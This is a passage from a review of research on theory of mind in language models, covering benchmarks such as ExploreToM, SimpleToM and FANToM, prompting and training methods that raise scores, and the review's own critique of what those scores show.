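| 3. Mark moves the prototype to a wooden chest | Chest | Cabinet | Chest | Cabinet | Cabinet |

The first two actions do not affect the prototype, but they determine who sees the third. Sarah is still in the room, so she learns that the prototype is in the chest and knows that David missed the move.

ExploreToM can also generate stories in which a character secretly watches an action, perhaps through a security camera, or misses it while looking at a phone. If David had secretly watched Mark, David would believe that the prototype was in the chest, but Sarah would still think David believed it was in the cabinet. In earlier generated tests, everyone who saw an event also knew who else had seen it.

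The program reads the correct answers off these records, so it doesn't need a language model to write them. A person also answered 100 of the questions, and 99% of those answers matched the program's.

GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest. But it also said Sarah would look in the cabinet, although she had been in the room when Mark moved the prototype. ChatGPT had made the same mistake about Natalie, who never left the room containing the ring. Since GPT-4o gave the right answer for Mark, it had evidently tracked the prototype's move to the chest and gone wrong at a later step.

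### Searching for hard stories

There are far too many possible stories to try them all, so ExploreToM uses A* search, a standard method for finding a cheap path through a large number of options. It builds stories three actions at a time. After each addition, it asks the model questions about the unfinished story *s* and calculates a cost:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s), with h(s) = 0.1 × (1 − p)

Here g(s) is the share of questions the model answers correctly. To find p, the program continues the story in 50 random ways and calculates the share that meet the researchers' requirements, such as having three characters and two rooms. It then extends the unfinished story with the lowest cost.

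Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of the questions about one unfinished story, and half the continuations meet the requirements. The cost is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the model correctly answers 30% of the questions about another story, but none of the continuations meet the requirements, the cost is 0.30 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.40. The program would extend the second story first, because the model's errors count for more than the requirements.

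Sclar and colleagues ran the search against three models in late 2024, using different combinations of actions. These are some of the scores on first-order questions, with 90 stories behind each figure:

| Actions, besides entering and leaving | Llama-3.1-70B | With secret or distracted witnesses | GPT-4o | With secret or distracted witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between containers | 18% | 0% | 40% | 25% |
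| Moving objects between containers and rooms | 11% | 10% | 9% | 16% |
| Chatting privately | 75% | 66% | 77% | 59% |

The 0% and 9% are the two models' lowest scores in any group. The questions about chats have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50% on them.

GPT-4o's score of 9% understates its accuracy on ordinary stories of this kind, because the program kept stories that the model got wrong, and 9% was its worst result out of 18. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about the stories found with GPT-4o, including second-order questions, it scored 61%. It scored 68% on the stories found with Llama and 74% on those found with Mixtral, so part of the difficulty was specific to the model. The search made the stories only slightly harder for Llama, which scored two percentage points higher when the team instead generated many stories at random and kept the hardest.

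### Is losing track of events the problem?

The team then separated questions whose answer depends on whose belief is being asked about from questions whose answer is the same for everyone. For example, David and Sarah think the prototype is in different places, but everyone who watched Anne walk into the kitchen thinks she is there. All three models did worse on the second kind, even though it should be easier because a model only has to know where things are. GPT-4o scored 37% on the second kind and 58% on the first, Llama 31% and 49%, and Mixtral 26% and 45%. Sclar and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reliable state tracking, meaning the ability to keep an up-to-date record of where things are.

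That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The paper's example of the easier kind of question still asks where a person *thinks* Anne is. A model biased toward answering that people in such stories are mistaken would get it wrong even if it had followed every move, as GPT-4o did on the question about Sarah. The breakdown also doesn't match the main results. For one group of stories, it gives Llama 42% and 20% on the two kinds of question, but the main table gives 18% overall, lower than either.

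Asking where the object is, without mentioning anyone's belief, would be a better check. GPT-3 answered nearly all such questions about ToMi's shorter stories correctly. ExploreToM's stories can have up to 15 actions, so losing track of events could well be more of a problem there, but these figures don't show how much more.

The team's training experiment also suggests that tracking events isn't the only problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 ExploreToM questions with their answers, which raised its score on ToMi from 68% to 95%. They also varied the share of training stories with at least one question whose answer depends on the person, and found that the model needed a high share to do well on ToMi. If it had only needed practice at following events, stories without any such questions should have worked too.

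Such stories are uncommon unless written deliberately. When the team generated stories at random with two people and two moves, everyone had the same beliefs in 87% of them. The team suspects that much of the text models learn from, such as news articles, has the same shortcoming. Sap and colleagues had made a similar argument about static text. The training made almost no difference on FANToM, where the score went from 0.3% to 0.2%. Sclar and colleagues attribute this to the length of FANToM's conversations, which are often more than three times as long as the longest training examples.

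### From seeing to believing

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, looked at the next two steps, noticing who perceived an event and inferring what that person believes as a result. In one of their ToMi stories, Ella and Lucas are in a cellar, where a pair of boots is in the cupboard. Lucas goes out to the porch, and Ella then moves the boots to the pantry. The researchers first had models list who perceived what each sentence described. They then gave the models the correct list and asked the original question, such as where Lucas will look for the boots.

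They tested eight models. These are the results for five of them on ToMi's false-belief stories, including a further experiment in which the team deleted every sentence that the character had not perceived:

| Model | Who perceived each sentence | Belief question | With the correct list | With unseen sentences deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 78% | 72% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 90% | 86% | 99% |
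| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89% | 28% | 38% | 99% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 92% | 60% | 61% | 97% |
| Llama-3 70B | 72% | 80% | 32% | 98% |

Claude 3 Sonnet shows the clearest gap between following events and inferring beliefs. It nearly always identified who had perceived what but usually got the character's belief wrong, and giving it the correct list of who perceived what helped only a little.

Jung and colleagues think that the models failed to disregard what the character hadn't seen. Psychologists call this ability inhibitory control, and it is closely linked to theory of mind in children. The last column supports their explanation, since the models did almost perfectly once the extra sentences were gone. But deleting those sentences also removes the need to think about Lucas. In the remaining text, the boots are in the cupboard, so the model can simply say where they are. The result therefore shows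 that the extra sentences interfered, but not that the models can reason from what Lucas saw to what he believes.

Llama scored 80% without the list and 32% with it, a drop that is hard to explain as a failure of theory of mind. On the true-belief stories, the list instead raised its score from 45% to 81%. The list seems to have made Llama more likely to name the real location in both kinds of story. It was presented as structured data, with names after every sentence, and this unusual layout may have affected the answers.

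The high perception scores may also partly reflect the instructions, which told the models to assume that characters perceive everything where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere. A model that applies this rule when the prompt states it might not apply it on its own when asked about the boots.

On FANToM, GPT-4o identified who had heard each remark with 98% accuracy in conversations where someone missed something, but it solved fewer than 1% of the sets of questions, even with a correct list of who had heard what. The two scores aren't comparable, because a model gets credit for each remark separately in the first task but has to answer five questions correctly in the second. GPT-4o solved only 2% of the sets even for the control conversations, where the returning person ends up informed. But in the conversations where someone did miss something, deleting what they had missed raised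 its score to 57%, so the extra information was evidently a large part of the difficulty.

Pi and colleagues had found GPT-4 weak at much the same step, inferring what Anna knew from what she saw in the transparent container.

### From believing to behaving

A model can also get the belief right and then ignore it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote very short stories to test this. In one, there is mould in a can of Pringles, and Mary takes the can off a supermarket shelf and heads for the cashier. Each story comes with three questions:

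- **Awareness:** is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** will she pay for the chips or report the mould? (Pay.)
- **Judgement:** she pays. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "see" and "notice", so the model being tested has to infer, for example, that nobody can see into a closed can. They cover ten kinds of everyday situation, including second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and wrongdoing that nobody witnessed. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human checkers all considered valid in every respect.

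They later added newer models, including GPT-5. The last three models in this table are reasoning models, and guessing would give 50% on each question:

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
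| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the character was unaware of the problem, but about half the time it predicted that she would act as if she knew. GPT-5 and Claude 3 Opus, an older model without built-in reasoning, both scored 64.4% on predicting behaviour.

GPT-4o's written reasoning about one story shows how this can happen. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox towards the community garden. GPT-4o wrote that because the toolbox contained a snake, the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control. Its reasoning did not address whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

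Gu and colleagues then put the awareness question and the model's own answer in front of it before asking the others:

| Model | Behaviour | With reminder | Judgement | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 82.8% | 15.3% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 58.2% | 89.5% | 10.0% | 25.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.0% | 96.9% | 24.9% | 84.1% |

With the reminder, all three models predicted behaviour well. They could usually predict what an unaware person would do, but without it they often didn't consider whether the person was unaware. Wagner and colleagues had already treated these as separate abilities. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state did not help GPT-4o, whose scores on behaviour and judgement both fell slightly. Asking it to think step by step raised its behaviour score to 62.8%, well below its score with the reminder.

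The judgement scores are harder to interpret. The character is unaware in every story and her action is always reasonable, so a model that tends to answer negatively would score very well on awareness and very badly on judgement. Strachan and colleagues had a similar problem with faux pas stories, where "didn't know" was always correct. The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous. Buying the chips is reasonable given what Mary knows, but a model might take the question to be whether buying mouldy chips is a good idea. Scores as low as 10% suggest that models were consistently answering a different question, since guessing would have done much better. Gu and colleagues report that people were more consistent across the three questions, which makes the ambiguity a weaker explanation for the models' low scores.

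The behaviour question avoids these problems because both options are ordinary actions, so it is better evidence that models fail to use what they have inferred about someone. The gap on this question varied by subject, though. It was small in stories about health products, possibly because safety training has made models more sensitive to such topics.

### From predicting to choosing a move

In all of these tests, the model makes predictions or judgements about other people but never has to interact with them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent. We usually assume that someone who can predict another person's behaviour will use that ability to adapt to them. Riemer and colleagues argue that most tests of language models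 rest on the same unchecked assumption. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the difference between literal and functional theory of mind the knowing-doing gap.

Riemer and colleagues measured literal theory of mind by how many of a partner's moves the model predicted correctly. For functional theory of mind they used regret, which is how much less the model earned than the best possible player would have. Over T rounds, it is:

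regret = (r*₁ − r₁) + (r*₂ − r₂) + ... + (r*ₜ − rₜ), with t = T

Here r is what the model earned in a round, and r* is what the best response to that partner would have earned.

In the simplest experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who made the same move every time. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which earns 1 point a round. Choosing at random would average 0, which is 1 point per round less than the best response, a shortfall called regret.

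| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

In rock-paper-scissors, Llama-2 predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played hardly better than chance. Choosing the three moves at random and equally often is a well-known strategy in game theory because no opponent can exploit it. But it wins only about a third of rounds against an opponent who always plays rock, when playing paper would win them all. The simple program, which keeps a table of how well each move has done, performed far better than Llama-2.

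Llama-2 and Mixtral made their predictions and chose their moves in response to separate prompts, so part of the gap may arise because they couldn't see their predictions when choosing. The team tested this by giving Mixtral its own prediction before it chose. Its regret fell to 0.643, from 0.881 when it was asked for a move in the same question-and-answer format without a prediction, but most of the regret remained.

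Riemer and colleagues told Llama-3 70B what its partner's next move would be. Its regret was still 0.238, or 0.153 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest reward. The learning program did better without being told either the partner's move or the scoring rules. Llama had nothing left to infer about its partner, so its remaining errors were failures to choose the winning move. Riemer and colleagues' definition still counts these errors as failures of functional theory of mind. High regret can therefore come from poor decision-making as well as from a failure to apply what the model knows about another agent.

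The team found the same gap in two other games. In the Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Mixtral predicted over 97% of a fixed partner's moves in both games, yet its regret was almost ten times what it would have been if it had acted on those predictions.

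### When a reasoning model plays

The last model in the table above, a smaller version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did about as well as the learning program against partners who always made the same move. In rock-paper-scissors it did so while correctly predicting only 64% of their moves. It played better than it predicted, the opposite of what Riemer and colleagues had expected.

Its results were erratic against partners who used variants of tit-for-tat, a strategy that responds to the other player's earlier moves. In the Battle of the Sexes it did much better than the program, with a regret of 0.045 compared with 0.468. In rock-paper-scissors its regret was 0.906, close to random play. In the prisoner's dilemma it predicted 89% of its partner's moves but had a regret of 4.789, compared with 0.248 for the program. Such partners make the game harder because the player has to consider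 how each move will affect the partner's next one.

Sohail and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 handled responsive opponents at least about as well as people did. In their inspection game, GPT-4.1 matched people when it had to predict the opponent's choice first, whereas similar help had made only a modest difference to Mixtral. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, have since proposed a test of functional theory of mind for embodied agents, which act in physical or simulated surroundings.

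### Choosing the same word

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests functional theory of mind with a word game that relies on Schelling points, which are choices people can converge on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious. The Google team includes Winnie Street and Geoff Keeling, who had earlier reported that GPT-4 matched adults on nested beliefs.

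Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they pick the same word. In one example, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It suits both professions |
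| The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon has only her own profession to go on, and the tailor can foresee this |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It has nothing to do with either profession |

The prompts state what each player knows, including whether the other player is aware of it. A model therefore only has to keep track of who knows what and act on it, not infer it. Two players choosing at random would both choose the expected word about 6% of the time.

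Rocca and colleagues ran 90 games with each of 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model, chose the expected word almost every time in the first two situations. The other models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and downloadable models with 1 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Most of the others chose the expected word only about 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other.

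When neither player knew the other's profession, most models succeeded in 10–30% of games if instructed to think about what the other player knew. Without that instruction, they almost always failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had trouble.

To find out why, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro classify the errors in the models' written reasoning. When one player knew more, the most common error was misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. The tailor would often pick "fabric" or "stitches", even though the surgeon didn't know she was playing with a tailor. When neither player knew the other's profession, they tended to choose the word for their own. But in many games, the reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly and the players still chose different words, so the models failed at using correct beliefs about the other player to make a good choice.

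This was a pilot study with only ten sets of professions and words. Its design may have favoured the winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the scenarios and so may make the intended associations more readily than the other models do. Each model also played only against itself, which could help two copies agree for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

No people played, so it isn't clear how many would choose "bicycle" either. The players don't know how the researchers picked the words. A tailor might think "stitches" is the obvious choice because it goes with both "fabric" and "scalpel", even if she remembers that the other player knows nothing about her.

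### The weakest steps, by generation

A model's success at one step of theory of mind doesn't always depend on the step before, although these tests treat the steps as a chain. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 won at rock-paper-scissors even though it predicted its partner badly, and Llama-3 was better at saying what Lucas believed when it didn't have the list of who had seen what. A low score on one step therefore doesn't always explain a low score on the next.

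The evidence is strongest that models from 2023 and 2024 without built-in reasoning struggled to infer beliefs and to use them to predict behaviour. They often failed to infer a character's belief when the story included something the character had missed, as Claude 3 Sonnet did on ToMi. In simpler stories, they often recognised that a character was unaware of something but failed to use this to predict her behaviour. GPT-4o scored 95.6% on awareness but only 49.5% on behaviour, and it is the best example because it could often make the prediction when given the reminder. The evidence that these models lose track of events is weaker, because it comes from stories chosen to make them fail and from questions that also involve beliefs.

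The reasoning models that followed in late 2024 and 2025 were still worse at using beliefs than at inferring them. GPT-5 recognised that the character was unaware in 98.5% of the SimpleToM stories but correctly predicted her behaviour in only 64.4%. Results from the word game suggest that in 2026 smaller models still confuse what they know with what others know, and sometimes choose badly even when they keep the two separate. Gemini 3.1 Pro made few such mistakes when either it or its partner knew something about the other. It struggled when neither knew anything about the other and the prompt didn't tell it to consider this.

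## Can prompts, added algorithms or training repair the failures?

Language models answer many more questions about a character's beliefs correctly when the story leaves out the events that the character missed. Since 2023, researchers have built this kind of help into algorithms and prompts, and have also trained small models directly on theory-of-mind questions. Most of these repairs raise scores, sometimes to nearly 100%, but the higher scores are hard to interpret because the help often does part of the reasoning that the test should measure.

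### A graph for every point of view

*Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presented SymbolicToM, a program that keeps track of beliefs in place of the language model. It builds one graph, or network of linked points, for the true state of the world and one for each point of view. The points stand for people, objects, containers and rooms, and the links record facts, such as that the celery is in the basket. For a story about Alice and Bob, it builds a separate graph for what each of them believes, one for what Alice thinks Bob believes and one for what Bob thinks Alice believes.

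In the team's example, Alice leaves some celery in a basket and goes out of the room. Bob, who has stayed behind, moves it to a box. The program goes through the story one sentence at a time. When it reaches the last sentence, it takes four steps:

1. A model that detects contradictions finds the links in the true-world graph that are now out of date, in this case the one between the celery and the basket.
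2. A language model restates the sentence as a result ("The celery is in the box"), and the program adds the matching link.
3. The program counts everyone connected to the new link as a witness. Bob is in the room with the box, so he is one. Alice lost her connection to the room when she left.
4. The program deletes the outdated link.

It then updates a graph only if everyone whose point of view it represents witnessed the change. Bob's own graph now has the celery in the box. The graph of what Bob thinks Alice believes still has it in the basket, because Alice did not witness the move.

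To find where Bob thinks Alice will look, the program picks that graph, collects the sentences its links are based on, and asks a language model a simpler question about them, "Where is the celery?" In those sentences, the celery never leaves the basket. When the team gave ChatGPT the whole story in May 2023, it answered that Bob would expect Alice to look in the box because he had moved the celery there.

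SymbolicToM raised GPT-3's average score on ToMi, the collection of generated Sally-Anne stories, by 38 percentage points to 92%. GPT-4's score on second-order false-belief questions rose from 64% to 89%. There were exceptions, such as LLaMA-13B, whose score on the same questions fell from 77% to 62%.

The team had first corrected ToMi, whose stories often omit which room a container is in. In one story, Ethan goes from the front yard to the kitchen before Oliver moves an object. In a small study, 80% of people gave the official answer about where Ethan thinks the object is when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. Presumably the others assumed the pantry was in the kitchen, where Ethan would have seen the move. Some of the models' earlier errors on ToMi may have had the same cause.

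Sclar and colleagues also changed the structure of the stories. For comparison, they trained a version of GPT-3 on 6,000 ToMi examples, which brought its score on ToMi itself to 98.5%:

| Altered story | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | GPT-3 trained on ToMi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two false-belief stories joined together | 58% | 100% | 51% |
| Three characters who see different moves | 62% | 100% | 68% |
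| One object moved among four containers | 97% | 100% | 32% |

The trained model had evidently learned ToMi's plots, while SymbolicToM worked on new plots. GPT-3.5 improved even more than GPT-4, from about 0% to 100% on the first two kinds of story, but its scores had been low because it refused to answer.

These stories contain the same types of action as ToMi, so they suit the program's rules. When the team reworded the sentences so that people "slithered" or "tiptoed" into rooms, SymbolicToM still helped but made more mistakes in adding and deleting links. SymbolicToM also assumes that people witness everything that happens where they are. That works for a small room, but the team point out that someone in the USA does not see everything that happens there.

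### Asking what the character knows

In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) let the language model do the filtering itself. Their method, SimToM, uses two prompts. The first gives the model the story and asks which events a particular character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the original question. The idea comes from simulation theory, a disputed account that says people understand each other by first imagining themselves in the other person's position and then answering from that perspective.

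In one story, a woman fills a cup with whole milk and doesn't see a man replace it with oat milk before a customer takes the drink. A model that reads the whole story will often say the woman believes she served oat milk, but the filtered story doesn't mention oat milk.

These are the scores on ToMi's false-belief questions, each with two options:

| Model | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | SimToM |
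|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.5% | 74.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.3% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama-2 13B | 39.3% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 40.0% |

The Llama models often declined to answer, which helps explain why they scored below 50%. On BigToM, which uses more natural stories that GPT-4 wrote, SimToM raised the other three models' scores considerably but made little difference to GPT-4's, which was already 89%.

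Splitting the task into two prompts mattered, and so did what the first prompt asked for. When Wilf and colleagues put both instructions in one prompt, GPT-3.5 scored only 58.8% on ToMi. When they used two prompts but the first asked for general reasoning instead of what the character knew, the model scored 31.8%. GPT-3.5 did best, at 96%, when four paid workers filtered the stories for it.

Outside such tests, usually no narrator reports everything, so there may be nothing to filter out. The team also tried SimToM on 30 questions about real situations, many of which called for guessing what someone was thinking. In one, a blogger wondered why a love interest hadn't replied, and GPT-3.5 sensibly suggested that the person might be busy with schoolwork. In another, it based its whole answer on something it had made up.

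Hiding events may not be the best approach even in simple stories. *PICTURE* (2026) instead has the model read the whole story and state what the character does not know, which worked significantly better than SimToM combined with step-by-step reasoning. The best method also seems to depend on the model. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared SimToM with a simplified SymbolicToM, in which the model writes its own record of beliefs, and found that their relative effectiveness varied.

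### Weighing guesses about a mind

SymbolicToM and SimToM infer a person's beliefs from what she has perceived, but people's actions also reveal their beliefs. If David opens a cabinet, finds it empty and then opens the stove, he is probably looking for something he thinks could be in either. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called thought tracing, which uses both kinds of evidence.

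Thought tracing is modelled on particle filters, which track something hidden, such as the position of a moving robot, by keeping several guesses and favouring those that fit each new observation. Here the guesses are sentences about what David is thinking. A language model first splits the text into events and David's actions, and infers what he perceived at each point. It then writes four equally weighted guesses about his thoughts and revises each one as the story goes on.

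Whenever David does something, the model judges how likely he would be to do it if each hypothesis were true. It chooses from six options, ranging from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The program converts these into scores L and then into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = Lᵢ / (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄)

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 add up to 1.6, so the weights are about 0.56, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.06. If a few hypotheses hold too much of the weight, the program draws a new set of four at random according to the weights, so that likely hypotheses get copied and unlikely ones tend to disappear. If the hypotheses become too similar, the model rephrases them. Finally, it summarises them for each step, and the model that answers the question receives the summaries along with the story.

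The team tried this with four models. These are GPT-4o's results, with those of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 for comparison:

| Test | GPT-4o | With chain of thought | With thought tracing | With both | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, reworded | 59.5% | 67.0% | 76.0% | 74.3% | 68.3% |
| BigToM | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| FANToM, joint score | 11.1% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.7% | 37.9% |
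| MMToM-QA (a person searching a home) | 56.5% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 49.0% |

Kim and colleagues claim that thought tracing improved every model on every test, but Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMToM-QA fell from 47% to 44%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored up to 76.5% on that test, higher than any model with thought tracing.

Much of the benefit seems to come from asking what the person perceived rather than from weighing hypotheses. Without the perception step, GPT-4o's score on the reworded ToMi stories fell by 16.2 points, almost to where it started. Giving all the hypotheses equal weight lowered it by only 4.2 points, and did not lower the FANToM score. The models also tended to misread searches. If David kept coming across the same object, they often guessed that he was looking for it, although he would have stopped searching once he found it.

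The reasoning models did unexpectedly poorly on true-belief questions about the reworded ToMi stories. Between its lowest and highest effort settings, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief ones. It seems to have become more likely to treat characters as mistaken. More effort improved o1's accuracy on true-belief questions, but only to 49%. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable models without built-in reasoning.

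### Training on the tests

Researchers can also change the model itself, for example through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, and training makes the attempts that receive more reward more likely. Theory-of-mind tests suit this method because a program can check the answers. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 3 points for a correct answer in the required format, −1 for a wrong answer in that format and −3 for anything else.

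Researchers trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and Hi-ToM. These benchmarks use generated stories and ask about up to four layers of belief. The researchers kept the four-layer questions out of training and used them for testing. On these, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 17.8% to 94.5%, and the smallest model from 23.8% to 85.8%. The larger model also improved from 54.9% to 81.1% on ToMi, which was not in the training data.

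But the smaller models largely stopped explaining their answers. The model with 1.5 billion parameters doubled its score on Hi-ToM while its responses became 88% shorter. The larger model kept reasoning at length. When Lu and colleagues gave that reasoning, without the conclusions, to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o-mini's score on the four-layer questions rose from 30.5% to 77.3%.

They then trained the same models on the correct answers alone, without rewarding any reasoning, and the scores were about as good and often better. This suggests that models can do well on these tests without working through anyone's beliefs step by step. The training data also contained obvious clues to the answers. In ExploreToM, "yes" was the right answer to 22% of the questions and "no" to only 4%, so the team left out the yes-or-no questions.

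Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, checked whether training also helps on less similar tests. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on different combinations of Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. Training on FANToM's two-option belief questions raised the model's score on them from 27% to 91.5%, but its score for listing who knew something in the same kind of conversation went from 43% to 40.9%. No combination significantly changed its score on OpenToM, a set of longer stories about moved objects.

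The results on Hi-ToM are stranger:

| Training | One layer | Two layers | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| One to three layers | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Four layers only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

The trained models answered questions about deeply nested beliefs more accurately than questions about simple ones. Sarangi and Salam conclude that the models had learned patterns in how the stories are generated. The characters leave the room one after another, so when a question names more people, the answer may more often be one of the object's early locations. Lu and colleagues had treated success on four-layer questions as generalisation, but this result makes that doubtful. The improvement they report on ToMi is better evidence of transfer, though ToMi's stories are also computer-generated and about moved objects.

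Sarangi and Salam used only one model and 900 training examples from each test, so larger models or more varied data might give better results. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) teaches models to write rules connecting what people perceive with what they do. GPT-5-mini wrote the example rules. The researchers considered a rule valid if the same model then answered the question correctly, which is a weak check because a model can reach the right answer despite a bad rule.

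### Was the ability missing or only unused?

Once the events that Sally missed are deleted from the story, a model can answer correctly just by saying where the marble is. Jung and colleagues' experiment with deleted sentences had the same problem. How much a correct answer shows therefore depends on who or what chose the deletions. The program's rules chose them in SymbolicToM, and people chose them when GPT-3.5 scored 96% on ToMi. Neither result shows that the model could work out what a character knows.

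SimToM is better evidence, since GPT-4 filtered the stories itself and still improved from 25.5% to 87.8%. GPT-4 apparently had much of the ability but didn't use it when asked directly. *PICTURE* also supports this view, because its models saw the whole story and had to separate the facts from what the character knew.

But Shapira and colleagues had warned that instructions can reveal how to solve a problem. If a prompt asks which events Sally knows about, the model no longer has to notice that her knowledge matters, and noticing this is part of what a theory-of-mind test should measure. Wilf and colleagues kept their prompt changes small because of a related warning. The objection applies less to the instruction to reason step by step, which doesn't mention knowledge and still raised GPT-4's score to 74.3%. The same instruction halved GPT-3.5's score, so there is much stronger evidence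 of an unused ability in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

One reply to the warning is that people use aids too. A crime writer might keep a chart of which characters know about the murder weapon, and nobody would conclude that she lacks theory of mind. This is a good reason to judge a product together with its built-in tools, but a weaker defence of the model alone, because the writer realised that she needed a chart and worked out what to put in it. SimToM's designers recognised the need for an aid on the model's behalf, and their program even picked out the name of the character whose knowledge mattered.

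Reinforcement learning gives the model no such help during the test, but gains from it don't necessarily show that training created the missing ability. De Haan and colleagues cite research suggesting that such training mainly helps a model find answers it could already reach some of the time. If so, large gains could mean that the model already had the ability. They could also mean that it learned only how to pass the test, which is the more likely explanation for the Qwen model that mastered FANToM's belief questions but got no better at listing who knew what.

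## Have the models of 2025 and 2026 closed the gap?

Models have largely closed the gap on the classic tests. The reasoning models of 2025 answered almost every question about the Sally-Anne stories and the Strange Stories correctly. On FANToM, which tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation, the best 2026 model in a recent rerun scored about 20 percentage points below people, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger. Models have more trouble identifying what someone believed before changing her mind, although most of the evidence comes from small or older models.

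### The classic tests, with reasoning

De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. They reused the tests that van Duijn had given to Dutch schoolchildren in 2023, and added new versions of seven of Ullman's altered stories. A model earned two points if its answer and explanation were both right, and one if the explanation came close or the model changed its mind when asked why. The team then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The averages for the altered stories are calculated from their question-by-question results:

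| Test | GPT-5 | R1 | Grok-3-mini | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally-Anne, first-order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sally-Anne, second-order | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strange Stories: sarcasm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Strange Stories: double bluff | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Five altered stories | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
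| Two altered stories (flower moved in plain view) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every model got full marks on the other five types of Strange Story, such as lies and jokes. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. In one story, a boy is cleaning the kitchen when a pack of flour falls out of a cabinet and bursts. His father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father had not yet seen the flour.

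The samples were too small to show which model is best. Grok-3-mini's 0.67 comes from one wrong answer in three stories, and a single partial mistake lowered a Strange Stories score to 0.83. The results do show that the models rarely fail such tests.

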